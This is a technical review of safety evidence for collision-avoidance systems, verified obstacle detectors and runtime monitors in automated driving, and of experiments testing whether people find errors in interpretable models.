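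Each encounter ran 20 times with different random errors. The altimeters had a constant error with a standard deviation of about 54 ft. The measured distance to the other aircraft had a constant error of typically 125 ft plus jitter of 50 ft, and the measured bearing was typically off by 12° to 18°. The table gives the number of near-collisions that remained per 100,000 encounters that would have led to one without a collision-avoidance system.

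| Flight paths | System | No sensor errors | Sensor errors | Sensor errors, one crew does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | TCAS II | 0 | 0.1 | 478 |
| Straight | ACAS Xa | 0 | 0 | 224 |
| Turns | TCAS II | 204 | 208 | 1,060 |
| Turns | ACAS Xa | 0 | 5 | 1,030 |
| Changes of vertical speed | TCAS II | 106 | 180 | 2,130 |
| Changes of vertical speed | ACAS Xa | 72 | 160 | 1,530 |
| Both | TCAS II | 314 | 393 | 3,330 |
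| Both | ACAS Xa | 196 | 343 | 3,980 |

When both crews responded, ACAS Xa was at least as safe as TCAS II on every type of path, but sensor errors reduced its safety more than TCAS II's on paths where vertical speeds changed. On the most complex paths, these errors raised the number of near-collisions by 75% for ACAS Xa and 25% for TCAS II. The percentages are rough because the figures without sensor errors come from only 50,000 runs each.

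Stroeve suggests that the developers may not have consistently included sensor errors when they optimised ACAS Xa, so that its decisions fit error-free conditions too closely. The more general rules of TCAS II have never been tuned in such detail. The explanation is plausible, but Stroeve did not test it, and it seems at odds with the developers' claim that weighted samples make ACAS X more robust to sensor noise. Optimising the table again with realistic errors and repeating the simulations would help show whether it is correct.

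The study also found a fault in how validation studies usually account for altimeter error. These studies simulate each encounter once without errors, record the vertical distance between the aircraft as they pass, and calculate the chance that altimeter errors would have brought the true distance below 100 ft. The combined standard deviation of the two altimeters' errors is 54 × √2 ≈ 76 ft, so a simulated gap of 200 ft has about a 10% chance of being a near-collision, and a gap of 400 ft has almost none.

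The error can also change which instruction the pilot receives, but this calculation assumes that it changes only the final distance. Stroeve shows two runs of an encounter that differed only in their random sensor errors. One crew did not respond in either run. In the first run, TCAS II issued an instruction to the other crew to level off and climb, and the aircraft passed 1,380 ft apart. In the second, the instruction was to keep descending, and they passed 53 ft apart.

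As a result, the usual method often understated the risk. Where paths included turns or changes of vertical speed, its estimates were 5% to 7% too low for TCAS II and 9% to 39% too low for ACAS Xa. The 39% applies to a very small risk of about 7 in 100,000. Stroeve suggests that developers may have used such estimates to tune ACAS Xa, which would have favoured decisions that look good under the flawed method.

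Near-collisions that the systems caused are harder to interpret. Stroeve also ran encounters in which the aircraft would have passed close to each other but safely. On the most complex paths, ACAS Xa turned 49 in 100,000 of these into near-collisions, compared with 34 for TCAS II. But in encounters that were dangerous to begin with, ACAS Xa prevented 50 more near-collisions per 100,000 than TCAS II did. TCAS II would therefore result in fewer near-collisions overall on such paths if close but safe encounters were more than about 3.4 times as common as dangerous ones. The artificial encounters do not reflect how often each kind occurs in real airspace, and Stroeve draws no final conclusion about which system is safer. In the 2013 tests, which used encounters modelled on American radar data, ACAS X caused half as many near-collisions as TCAS.

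### Pilots who do not respond

The last column of the table shows that an unresponsive crew had a much larger effect than the choice of system. On the most complex paths, one unresponsive crew made near-collisions 8.5 times as frequent with TCAS II and 11.6 times as frequent with ACAS Xa. When both crews responded, the two systems differed by only 13%.

Crews often do not respond to advisories as instructed. A survey of 3,800 pilots implied that they do not follow about 11% of advisories. In European radar data, 27% of crews had not reacted or had moved the wrong way 8 seconds after a first instruction to climb or descend. In data from large American airports, only 62% of crews responded to a first instruction of this kind.

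Stroeve also simulated crews that each had a 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory. If they never changed their minds, both crews would ignore their instructions in 1% of encounters, making at least 1,000 near-collisions per 100,000 encounters inevitable. If they reconsidered when a new advisory came, near-collisions on the most complex paths fell from about 2,000 per 100,000 encounters to 761 for TCAS II and 947 for ACAS Xa.

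Small variations in pilot response also changed which system did better. With the standard pilot, ACAS Xa had 343 near-collisions on these paths and TCAS II had 393. When every pilot responded, but with realistic differences in delay and acceleration, ACAS Xa had 489 and TCAS II had 463. The developers had used a range of pilot delays in the optimisation to avoid this kind of sensitivity, so including a source of uncertainty in a model does not guarantee robustness to it.

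A 2022 European validation, which Stroeve cites, was more favourable to ACAS Xa. It found a safety gain over TCAS II of 16% to 24% when pilots followed their instructions and 47% when one pilot did not, with about 60% fewer alerts. In 2023, international rules still required TCAS II version 7.1 for commercial air transport, and ACAS Xa was its intended successor. Some Airbus aircraft can follow TCAS instructions automatically, which deals with unresponsive crews more directly than a better lookup table would.

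### From rules to a table to a network

Each step away from written rules changes what an inspector can check. With TCAS II, an inspector can trace an alert to particular conditions and ask why an engineer chose each threshold. The number of rules and their interactions make this difficult.

An inspector can look up the advisory for any situation listed in the ACAS X table, and a program can check every entry. The reasons for the advisories are in the probabilities and penalties used to calculate them, which are much shorter than the table and open to criticism. But no entry includes a condition that explains it. To find out why the advisory is to climb at 200 ft but there is no advisory at 300 ft, someone has to repeat the calculation and compare the penalties.

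The score table for ACAS Xu, the ACAS X variant for drones, was too large for some aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 small neural networks that were trained to reproduce the table's scores, which reduced the storage from more than 2 GB to less than 3 MB. Each network has six layers of 50 units and about 13,000 parameters.

The networks only approximate the table, so checking the table no longer establishes what the aircraft will do. An inspector cannot check every case either, because the networks accept any combination of distances, angles and speeds. Katz and colleagues instead used an algorithm that can prove a stated property for a whole range of inputs or find an input that violates it. It proved several properties and found violations of others. Such a proof can be stronger than testing, but it covers only the properties someone specified.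 It was feasible because the networks were small and had just five inputs, whereas a camera image has many thousands.

### Rule-based driving planners

Planners for driverless cars can also use either written or trained decision logic. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares the two on nuPlan, a benchmark in which a planner controls a simulated car in scenes from recorded traffic.

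Their rule-based planner follows the centre line of its lane. It combines five target speeds with three sideways positions to produce 15 candidate paths, simulates each one a few seconds ahead, and scores it for collisions, progress and comfort. It then follows the path with the best score. This planner drove better than the learned planners of the time. A version of it with a small added network won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, but the network adjusted only the later part of the planned path and so had little effect on the driving.

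In *PLUTO* (2024), Cheng and colleagues reported that a planner trained to imitate human drivers had overtaken the rule-based planner on nuPlan when a rule-based step scored the network's proposals. That same year, Hallgarten and colleagues built a harder set of scenes with unusual situations that are rare in nuPlan, and found that neither rule-based nor learned planners could handle them safely.

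The nuPlan result also provides little evidence about driving with poor perception, because the benchmark gives the planner the positions of surrounding vehicles and pedestrians. In a real car, those positions come from learned perception and contain errors. An error in an object's position resembles sensor noise, and the planner can allow for it with a wider margin or a Kalman filter. A missing object is more serious, because if the detector overlooks a parked car, none of the 15 simulated drives contains it, and the planner may give its best score to a path that hits it.

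## Obstacle detection with proven limits, alone and beside a neural network

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control for which investigators have published reports. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash cushion in its path. In the fourth, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person.

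Bansal and colleagues analysed Depth Clustering, a hand-written detector that takes a laser scan as input, and derived the exact conditions under which it detects an obstacle. The analysis allows for small errors in the measured distances, but it assumes that there is no fog or rain and that every surface reflects the laser normally.

### From recognising objects to detecting that something is there

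Salay and Czarnecki suggested that engineers may be able to specify obstacle avoidance fully even though they cannot specify "pedestrian". Bansal and colleagues give an argument for this. Staying outside the area of each obstacle is the same as staying outside their combined area, so to avoid collisions a vehicle has to know where obstacles are but not what they are. Labels still help to predict how objects will move, and Bansal and colleagues leave that to neural networks.

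The detector is exempt from several other requirements. An obstacle's exact height doesn't matter unless the whole obstacle is above the vehicle, like an overhead sign. The detector can ignore a car completely hidden behind a wall if it detects the wall. It can also report an obstacle as closer than it is, since this only makes the vehicle brake too early.

The detector still has to limit how far it overestimates a distance, because the vehicle may otherwise brake too late, and it has to detect enough of the obstacle's width. Bansal and colleagues represent each obstacle by a short line that the vehicle must not cross, drawn on the road at the obstacle's nearest point and at right angles to the line of sight. In their test, detections had to cover at least 75% of this line and could overestimate the distance by at most 10 cm plus 5%, which is 3.1 m for an obstacle 60 m away.

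### How the angle test works

A rotating laser scanner has a vertical stack of lasers, each tilted at a fixed angle. At every step of the rotation, the stack produces one column of distances. Depth Clustering starts with the lowest return in the column, which it assumes came from the road, and works upwards. For each pair of successive returns, it calculates the angle of the line between them:

α = arctan(difference in height / difference in horizontal distance).

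On a flat road α is 0°, and on the back of a truck it is 90°. If α changes by more than a threshold from one pair to the next, the algorithm marks the upper point and every point above it in the column as obstacles. Bansal and colleagues set the threshold at 10°.

Suppose the scanner is 2.18 m above the road and its beams are 0.3° apart. One beam meets the road at 19.5 m, and the next hits a box at 20 m, 5 cm above the ground. The line between these points rises 5 cm over 50 cm, an angle of 5.7°, so the algorithm treats the second point as road. The third beam is 16 cm above the road at 20 m. If the box is 20 cm tall, this beam hits it directly above the second one, the angle jumps to 90° and the algorithm detects the box. If the box is 10 cm tall, the third beam passes over it and the algorithm misses it.

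### What the theorem covers

The theorem assumes a flat road, an upright obstacle and exact readings. Under these assumptions, Depth Clustering detects the obstacle if and only if either at least two beams in a column hit it, or one beam hits it and the line from the last point on the road to that hit is steeper than the threshold.

In the proof for two beams, the first angle is α and the next is 90°, so the successive changes are α and 90° − α. They add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, which exceeds any threshold below 45°.

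Because the theorem is an "if and only if" statement, it also identifies what the detector will miss, such as the 10 cm box. An engineer can use the beam angles and the scanner's height to calculate the height of the shortest obstacle that the detector is certain to find at each distance. For the scanner in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recordings from driverless cars, Bansal and colleagues found that this height stayed below half a metre over the whole 75 m range.

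They derived similar conditions for obstacles with sloping surfaces, for obstacles raised off the ground and for roads whose slope changes. A surface no steeper than the threshold is undetectable, so a long, shallow ramp would look like road.

The analysis covers sensor noise by allowing each distance to be wrong by up to a known percentage and calculating the smallest and largest angles these errors could produce. One commercial scanner is accurate to within 2 cm. For the 20 cm box, the two hits are about 10.6 cm apart in height. If one reading is 2 cm too long and the other 2 cm too short, the line between them tilts from 90° to about 69°. The change from the previous angle is still more than 60°, so the algorithm detects the box. An obstacle that only one beam hits can have much less margin, because its angle may already be close to the threshold.

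This result assumes that the scanner's errors stay within a strict bound. The normal distribution in the earlier braking example has no such bound, so very large errors are unlikely but possible. Someone therefore has to establish that the bound holds for the scanner.

The theorem also has three validity conditions:

- Every beam that meets a solid surface within range must return a measurable echo from the first thing it hits. Rain, fog, smoke and dust can break this condition, and so can extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
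- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it as the scanner turns. For the Waymo scanner, this means about 17 cm at a distance of 75 m.
- At least one beam must meet the road in front of the obstacle. The Waymo scanner's lowest beam reaches the road at 6.7 m, so closer obstacles need other sensors.

The theorem covers only the step that separates ground from obstacles. The complete software also groups points into objects and filters out noise. If the filter discarded the few points on a distant obstacle, the software could miss an obstacle that the first step is proven to detect.

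### From detection range to safe speed

A guaranteed detection range gives a speed limit. A vehicle travelling at speed v covers vL during a delay of L seconds and v²/(2a) while braking at a constant rate a. If it must stop within a distance D, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Suppose the vehicle detects every relevant obstacle within 60 m, starts braking after 0.5 s and slows at 6 m/s². Then aL = 3 and 2aD = 720, so v = √729 − 3 = 24 m/s, or about 86 km/h. At this speed it travels 12 m before braking and 48 m while braking.

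If the detection range fell to 30 m, the limit would be about 16 m/s. If the range stayed at 60 m but a wet road halved the braking rate, the limit would be 17.5 m/s. The calculation assumes the obstacle is stationary or moving away, because an oncoming car would cover part of the 60 m itself.

To use the same formula with a neural network, an engineer would need a distance within which the network never misses a relevant obstacle. Testing can show how often a network missed obstacles at each distance in a set of recordings, but it does not produce a rule, like the two-beam condition, that also applies to obstacles outside the test.

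### The test on Waymo recordings

Bansal and colleagues tested the complete algorithm on 16 scenes that they chose at random from the clear-weather recordings in Waymo's validation set. The scenes included city streets, residential areas and highways.

| Stage | Number of obstacles |
|---|---|
| Labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects | 98,224 |
| Of these, beyond 6.7 m | 93,030 |
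| Of these, a collision risk before the vehicle could stop | 7,565 |
| Detected, according to the automatic check | 7,402 |
| Possible misses | 163 |
| Possible misses that reviewers attributed to inaccurate labels | 153 |
| Possible misses that reviewers attributed to split detections | 10 |
| Remaining misses | 0 |

The automatic check flagged 2.2% of the relevant obstacles, so the result of zero misses depends on the manual review. Most of the decisions seem reasonable. In one example, the labelled box was visibly larger than the vehicle, so the detection covered 73.5% of the required line, just below the 75% limit. The ten split detections are more debatable. In these cases, the algorithm divided one vehicle into two boxes, and the second box failed the distance requirement. Bansal and colleagues argued that the two boxes together should count as a detection, which relaxed the scoring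 rule after they had seen the results.

The review was also one-sided, because it covered only the possible misses. Label errors could also have made a real miss look like a detection among the other 7,402 obstacles. Reviewing a random sample of those would have shown how often this happened.

The scoring rule is also lenient towards false alarms, since a detection can count even if it is much too close. A faulty detector that always reported a wall one metre ahead would score perfectly on this test. Depth Clustering is clearly better than such a detector, but Bansal and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the Waymo scenes. The test therefore gives little indication of how often a vehicle relying on the detector would brake unnecessarily.

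The 7,565 obstacles are not independent trials either, because the counts include the same object in successive scans. All ten split detections involved one vehicle. Treating each obstacle as a separate trial would make any statistical limit on the miss rate look better than it is.

Nearly all of the labelled objects would have been much taller than the half-metre limit, so the test barely tried the detector on the low obstacles for which the theorem matters most. Bansal and colleagues say the absence of misses is not surprising. They did not run a neural network on the same scenes, so the result is evidence that the written detector works in clear weather, but not that it works better than a network.

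### Fog and other bad weather

A second paper, *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), estimates how much fog would shorten the detection range. It assumes that the scanner needs a fixed minimum share of its light to get through the air, so its range is inversely proportional to how strongly the air weakens the beam. With typical values of 0.1 for clear air, 1 for haze and 10 for fog, the range falls by a factor of 10 in haze and 100 in dense fog.

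A 75 m range would therefore shrink to 7.5 m in haze and 75 cm in dense fog. With the same brakes and delay, the safe speeds would be about 7 m/s and 1.2 m/s. In dense fog, even the nearest road return, at 6.7 m, would be out of range, so the theorem's third condition would also fail.

Bansal and colleagues call this a rule of thumb and leave an accurate calculation to later work. The rule probably overstates the loss of range, because it attributes all of the weakening to the air, while light also spreads out as it travels, which limits a scanner's range even on a clear day. But the rule covers only lost echoes, and droplets can also reflect the beam early and produce points where there is no obstacle.

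These figures are calculated, and neither paper measures how the written detector or a neural network performs in real fog, rain or dust, so we cannot tell from them which kind would fail first. An engineer can learn from the analysis in advance that the guarantee lapses in fog, but to act on that, the vehicle needs a reliable way to recognise fog and estimate the remaining range. Depth Clustering uses the same 10° threshold in all conditions, whereas CFAR radar detection sets its threshold from an estimate of the background around each cell.

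### Perception Simplex: a written detector that can override the network

*Perception Simplex* places Depth Clustering beside ordinary self-driving software that uses neural networks. It follows the Simplex architecture from control engineering, in which a simple, well-understood controller takes over when a more capable one becomes unsafe. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) mentions a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, where a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws keeps the aircraft within safe limits.

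In the driving version, the planner normally uses the obstacles that the neural network detects. A monitor compares these with the obstacles from Depth Clustering. If the network's detections don't cover one of the Depth Clustering obstacles, the monitor calculates whether the vehicle could hit it before stopping, and brakes if so. The design also requires a speed limit based on the proven detection range.

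Bansal and colleagues tested the design in simulation with Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The car had to pass another vehicle in its path. They ran each combination of eight starting speeds (5 to 40 m/s), ten starting distances (10 to 100 m) and three set-ups ten times, for a total of 2,400 runs. In the first set-up, Apollo drove alone. In the second, the car braked from the start, the safest option available. In the third, the researchers removed the obstacle from the network's output and left the monitor to handle it.

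The calculated speed limit was 17.71 m/s (about 64 km/h). Below this limit, the monitored car had the same outcomes as the car that braked immediately. Some collisions were unavoidable. For example, a car that starts at 15 m/s and brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs 15 m to stop, so it will hit a vehicle 10 m away even if it brakes immediately. Above the limit, the monitored car crashed more often than the car that braked immediately.

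The speed limit implies a guaranteed detection range of only about 21 m, although the simulated laser could measure up to 100 m. The scanner's 32 beams were spread over 41°, about 1.3° apart, so beyond that range the theorem could not guarantee that a beam would hit the back of a car 75 cm high. More beams would raise the speed limit without any change to the algorithm.

The simulation did not test the limit closely, because the nearest starting speeds were 15 and 20 m/s. The formula used a delay of 10 ms, but the worst measured computing times for the detector and the monitor add up to about 48 ms. Using 48 ms would change the limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s, although waiting for the next laser scan would add more delay.

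The evidence on false alarms is even thinner. In one comparison, the car started at 1 m/s and drove past an obstacle in the next lane. The monitor caused some extra braking but had little effect on the car's speed. At higher speeds, false alarms sometimes helped the car stop in time by making it brake before it had properly detected the obstacle. That benefit would not justify false alarms on a highway, where a car behind may not be able to stop.

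The monitor corrects only the network's failures to detect obstacles. If a deer jumps into the road and the network misses it, the monitor brakes. Once the network detects the deer, the monitor returns control to the planner, even if the car then hits the deer. Bansal and colleagues chose this design because hitting the deer may be safer than swerving into other traffic, and the monitor cannot determine which is safer. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover bad decisions about obstacles the network has detected.

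### Certified Control: a small program that checks evidence

Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor with its own simple perception will struggle to be small enough to verify while also intervening when, and only when, there is real danger. For example, a monitor that brakes for every nearby laser point will stop for snowflakes. If it brakes only when at least 10% of the points are too close, it may ignore a motorcycle that covers fewer. An algorithm that could distinguish snow from motorcycles would make the monitor more complex and harder to verify.

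Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and their solution relies on this. The main system can use any method, including neural networks, to decide that the road is clear. It then selects laser points that support this conclusion and sends them to a small checker as a "certificate". In the intended design, the scanner signs each point electronically so that the main system cannot invent any, but the experiments on the car left out this step.

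The checker tests whether the laser points are all farther away than the stopping distance, whether they reach both edges of the lane and its top and bottom, and whether the gaps between neighbouring points are below a set size. Each point is evidence that the line from the scanner to it is clear. If the largest permitted gap is 20 cm in both directions, any object more than 20 cm wide and 20 cm tall within the stopping distance would have blocked at least one of these lines.

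Jackson and colleagues proved this argument by hand and also proved that the checker's code carries out the three tests correctly. The checker had 32 lines of code. The snow-filtering program that produced the certificates had 2,162, but 2,064 of those came from two general-purpose libraries. The researchers wrote the other 98, about three times as many as in the checker. The difference would be far greater for a system that used a large neural network.

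They tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow. The main program removed the confetti from the certificate, and the checker accepted it when the lane was clear. They then altered the program to also remove thin plastic cables that represented fallen branches. This left overly wide gaps in the certificate, so the checker rejected it and stopped the car. The tests show that the mechanism works but do not measure its rate of misses or false alarms.

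The checker can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so the car would stop for both. A tall pole narrower than the permitted gap could go undetected. The car may also stop on a clear road if a bug prevents the main program from producing a good certificate. Jackson and colleagues defend this as normal practice for critical software, but accept that it is a problem when stopping is dangerous.

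They also built a checker for lane markings in camera images. It tests whether the proposed lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then whether they match bright lines or edges in the image. On recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, it caught several mistakes by the neural network. It also rejected a correct lane because one of its lines had faded, and it had trouble when waiting cars hid the markings. Jackson and colleagues regard this certificate as inherently less trustworthy than the laser one, because a laser point is physical evidence of a clear path, while a bright pixel might come from a lane marking or from sunlight on a barrier.

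### Failures through a shared sensor

A second detector helps most when it fails at different times from the first. Suppose a neural network misses one obstacle in 100 and a rule-based detector misses one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100,000 cases. But if both depend on one laser scanner, and the scanner returns nothing from one obstacle in 1,000, both will miss the same obstacle at least once in 1,000 cases. That is about 100 times the rate for independent failures.

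Perception Simplex and the laser version of Certified Control both rely on accurate readings from the scanner, but they respond differently when it fails. The table is inferred from the two designs. Neither team tested its system with real fog or glass.

| Problem | Perception Simplex | Certified Control |
|---|---|---|
| The network overlooks an object that the laser measures well | The monitor brakes | The certificate contains points that are too close, or a gap, so the checker rejects it |
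| Fog absorbs the echoes | Depth Clustering has no points to mark as an obstacle, so the car continues unless the speed limit allows for the shorter range | The certificate has too few points, so the checker rejects it |
| Snowflakes reflect the laser | The monitor may brake for nothing | The checker accepts the certificate if the main system removes the snow and enough points remain |
| The laser passes through a glass obstacle | The monitor does not brake | The points beyond the glass appear to prove that the path is clear |

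As the second row shows, Perception Simplex needs evidence of an obstacle before it brakes, while Certified Control needs evidence of a clear path before it lets the car continue. Missing data can therefore lead Perception Simplex to treat the road as clear, whereas it makes Certified Control stop. Certified Control's requirement is safer in fog, but it could cause needless stops in open country, where some beams may meet nothing within range and leave gaps in the certificate.

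A camera or radar could help with some of these failures. Bansal and colleagues plan to combine several kinds of sensor, each with an algorithm they can analyse. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the checker its own sensor. In either case, an engineer would still have to show that the same weather does not disable both sensors.

### Fuzzy rules that state when perception is unreliable

Another kind of monitor checks the conditions instead of the obstacles. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained readable rules to predict when a camera network, a version of YOLO, would miss objects. The images came from BDD100K, a collection of driving recordings in varied weather.

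The monitor describes each image by its weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and sharpness. During training, it groups similar images around typical examples, and each group gets a rule of the form "if the conditions resemble this example, perception is reliable". The rules are "fuzzy" because an image can belong to a group to some degree. The degree is

1/(1 + d²/σ²),

where d is the distance from the typical example and σ is the spread of the group. An image at a distance of σ belongs to the group with a degree of 0.5, and one at 3σ with a degree of 0.1.

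The method produced ten groups from 6,127 images. Eight predicted reliable perception and two predicted misses. The typical examples of the two unreliable groups were a dark city street on a clear night and a city street on an overcast day. The typical example of one reliable group was a snowy city street in daytime. An inspector might reasonably ask why snow should be safer than cloud, and whether the data contained enough snowy images to support that rule. Such a rule would be harder to see in a neural network trained for the same job.

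Salvi and colleagues then excluded the unreliable conditions and compared their monitor with others on the remaining test images. All figures in the table are percentages of those images.

| Monitor | Correct warnings of a missed object | Needless warnings | Correct warnings of a hazardous miss | Needless warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random warnings | 20.2% | 23.6% | 0.15% | 43.1% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 20.6% | 0.11% | 39.6% |
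| Neural network | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0.48% | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0% | 3.2% |

The fuzzy monitor rarely interrupted the system, but it also rarely detected a problem. The camera network missed at least one object in about 41% of the images, and the monitor gave a warning for only about 4% of those. It caught none of the hazardous misses, defined here as failures to detect a stopped car ahead, but there were only about a dozen, so the estimate is rough. Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor improves safety while keeping the system available, but these results support only the claim about availability.

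They attribute the small safety gain to having already excluded the conditions in which perception was unreliable. That may apply to the rare hazardous misses, but in the wider test 41% of the images had missed objects, so the monitor still had plenty to detect.

None of the other monitors in the table is a good alternative. The neural network caught about 85% of the hazardous misses, but it gave needless warnings in 77% of all images. Random warnings given equally often would have caught nearly as many misses. The decision tree, which is also readable, did about as well as random warnings.

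The comparison is also inconsistent. The objects the camera network missed, whether or not a monitor caught them, should add up to the same total for every monitor. The reported totals range from 40% to 47% of images, so the researchers may not have scored all the monitors on the same images.

Weather and brightness may be too coarse to predict individual misses. A camera network can miss one parked car in good light and detect the next. The rules could still help engineers decide where to allow a system to operate, if they check each condition against enough data.

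### Rules that correct an image

Written rules can also correct a network's output directly. The Lamarr Institute article *Plants don't walk on the street* describes this approach for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a category such as road, plant or pedestrian. Fog, snow or overexposure can cause the network to label a person on a crossing as a plant, which a human would immediately see is absurd.

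The method uses rules such as "if an object is on a pedestrian path and near traffic lights, it is a pedestrian". These rules have exceptions, because the object could be a dog or a roadworks barrier. The method therefore uses probabilistic soft logic, in which statements can be partly true and each rule has a weight learned from data. This logic usually calculates the truth of "A and B" as A + B − 1, or zero if that is negative. If "on a pedestrian path" has a truth value of 0.9 and "near traffic lights" has 0.8, the combined condition has 0.7. The rule then pushes the score for "pedestrian" towards at least 0.7, and its weight determines how strongly. The network's prediction also affects the score, so a strong prediction can outweigh a weak rule.

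The Lamarr Institute reports that the rules made segmentation more robust to natural image distortions, but gives no figures. The experiment also skipped the hardest step, finding the outlines of objects in the distorted images. The researchers took the outlines from the ground-truth annotations, so the rules only had to decide what each object was. In real fog, the network might merge a pedestrian with the background, leaving no separate object for a rule to relabel. The method can therefore correct a wrong category, but it would need another source, such as a laser scanner, to find an object the network missed.

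## Experiments on whether people find errors in inspectable models

Making a rule readable helps prevent accidents only if someone reads the rule and notices what is wrong with it. An operator, such as a nurse or a pilot, judges one output while the system is running, often within seconds, whereas an engineer reviews the whole model before release and may have weeks. People could be bad at finding errors as operators and good at it as engineers, so an experiment on one role does not establish how well people do in the other.

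### A price model with a visible weakness

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people, recruited online, estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others only its output. The model had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The researchers matched the two-input and eight-input versions to give the same rounded prediction for all but one flat, so any difference in behaviour came mainly from what participants were shown.

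The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms the flat has. To exploit this, the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced $700,000 higher than a one-bathroom flat of the same size. Each input was measured accurately, but the combination was unusual, so this is a small case of distribution shift.

People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box. On unusual flats, seeing the formula often made people worse at correcting the model.

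| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of the formula on correcting the three-bathroom flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every flat before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without warning | 397 | No guess at the model's output | Smaller corrections |
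| 4, with warning | 403 | A message in red pointed out the odd combination | No significant difference |

In the first two experiments, people estimated the price of a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and their estimates could be checked against its sale price. People without a model were more accurate than people with one. Among those with a model, people who saw the formula were less accurate than people who did not.

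Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the flat. The fourth experiment supports this, because the warning removed the difference. The researchers already knew which flats were unusual, but a working system would need a runtime monitor to recognise them. That may be hard, since Salvi's fuzzy monitor warned about only 4% of the images with missed objects.

The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and they used only one kind of model. The results are still some evidence that showing an operator the formula can do harm. In the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight coefficients also had the most trouble predicting the model's output.

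Longer calculations cause similar problems in other readable models. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output for a given input, and then how it would change if the input changed slightly. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

### Teachers and property professionals

For *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues ran two surveys, each with people who worked in the relevant field. In one, 168 people from school education saw models that predicted whether a Portuguese student would fail the final year. In the other, 168 people from the property industry saw models that predicted whether a house near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000.

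Each participant saw one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one black box. Some black boxes came with SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house, then named the input they thought affected its predictions most overall.

In both surveys, the readable models as a group did not differ significantly from the black boxes on either task. Participants found the readable models more confusing. People did worst at naming the most important input when they saw the decision tree, because many chose whichever input was at the top of the diagram or at one of its ends. The 76 people who saw the housing tree split mainly among three inputs, chosen by 30, 24 and 20 people, while 71 of the 84 who saw the linear formula chose the same input.

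This is good evidence that users do not automatically understand a tree diagram, but weaker evidence that they understood the black boxes. Bell and colleagues gave every group an overview of how important each input was, so people with a plain black box already had the answer to the question about importance, and people with the tree had more to read. Some participants also thought this question was about the individual case, not the whole model. Predicting an output may also require no knowledge of the model, since a teacher can guess that poor first-year grades will lead to a prediction of failure.

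Neither task asked anyone to find a mistake. A person could predict a faulty model's output correctly and still accept it.

Bell and colleagues also suggest that a black box can be both the most accurate model and the one people understand best, but their housing data support this less well than it seems. The black box in their survey was a random forest. Among the quarter of houses that each model ranked highest, the random forest and the best readable model were each right for about 78%, and XGBoost for about 85%. Over all houses, the best black box was 89% accurate and the best readable model 88%.

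### Clinicians with an explained prediction

A prototype network justifies its answer by pointing to similar parts of training images, which an operator can check against the raw signal. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested one with ten clinicians, who estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. They worked first without help, then with the network's estimate, and finally with its explanation as well.

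| Help available | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 23.5 days |
| The network's estimate | 15.7 days |
| The estimate and the explanation | 14.3 days |

The network's own average error was 9.4 days. Its estimates clearly helped, but the further gain from the explanations was not statistically significant. With only ten clinicians, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The clinicians also saw the explanations last, so practice might account for some of the change. Some clinicians did worse with explanations, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand predicted who would.

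A more relevant measure for error detection is how often clinicians relied on the network when its estimate was better than theirs and resisted it when it was worse. They did so in 66% of cases without explanations and 69% with them, again not a significant difference, although their confidence rose slightly. Two of the ten agreed with the network throughout both assisted stages, so they provided no check on it. Clinicians do not normally estimate age by eye, which may have made them more willing to defer.

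Explanations can do harm when the advice is wrong. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study in which explanations of incorrect predictions led clinicians to choose worse antidepressant treatments. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment on recognising architectural styles in which incorrect explanations lowered people's performance both while they worked with the system and afterwards, when they worked alone. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* links this over-reliance to time pressure: a tidy explanation directs people towards evidence that fits the model's answer, and they stop looking for other evidence.

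Other experiments have found that explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The results probably differ partly because the tasks differ. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deception but added little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, which most readers can do unaided.

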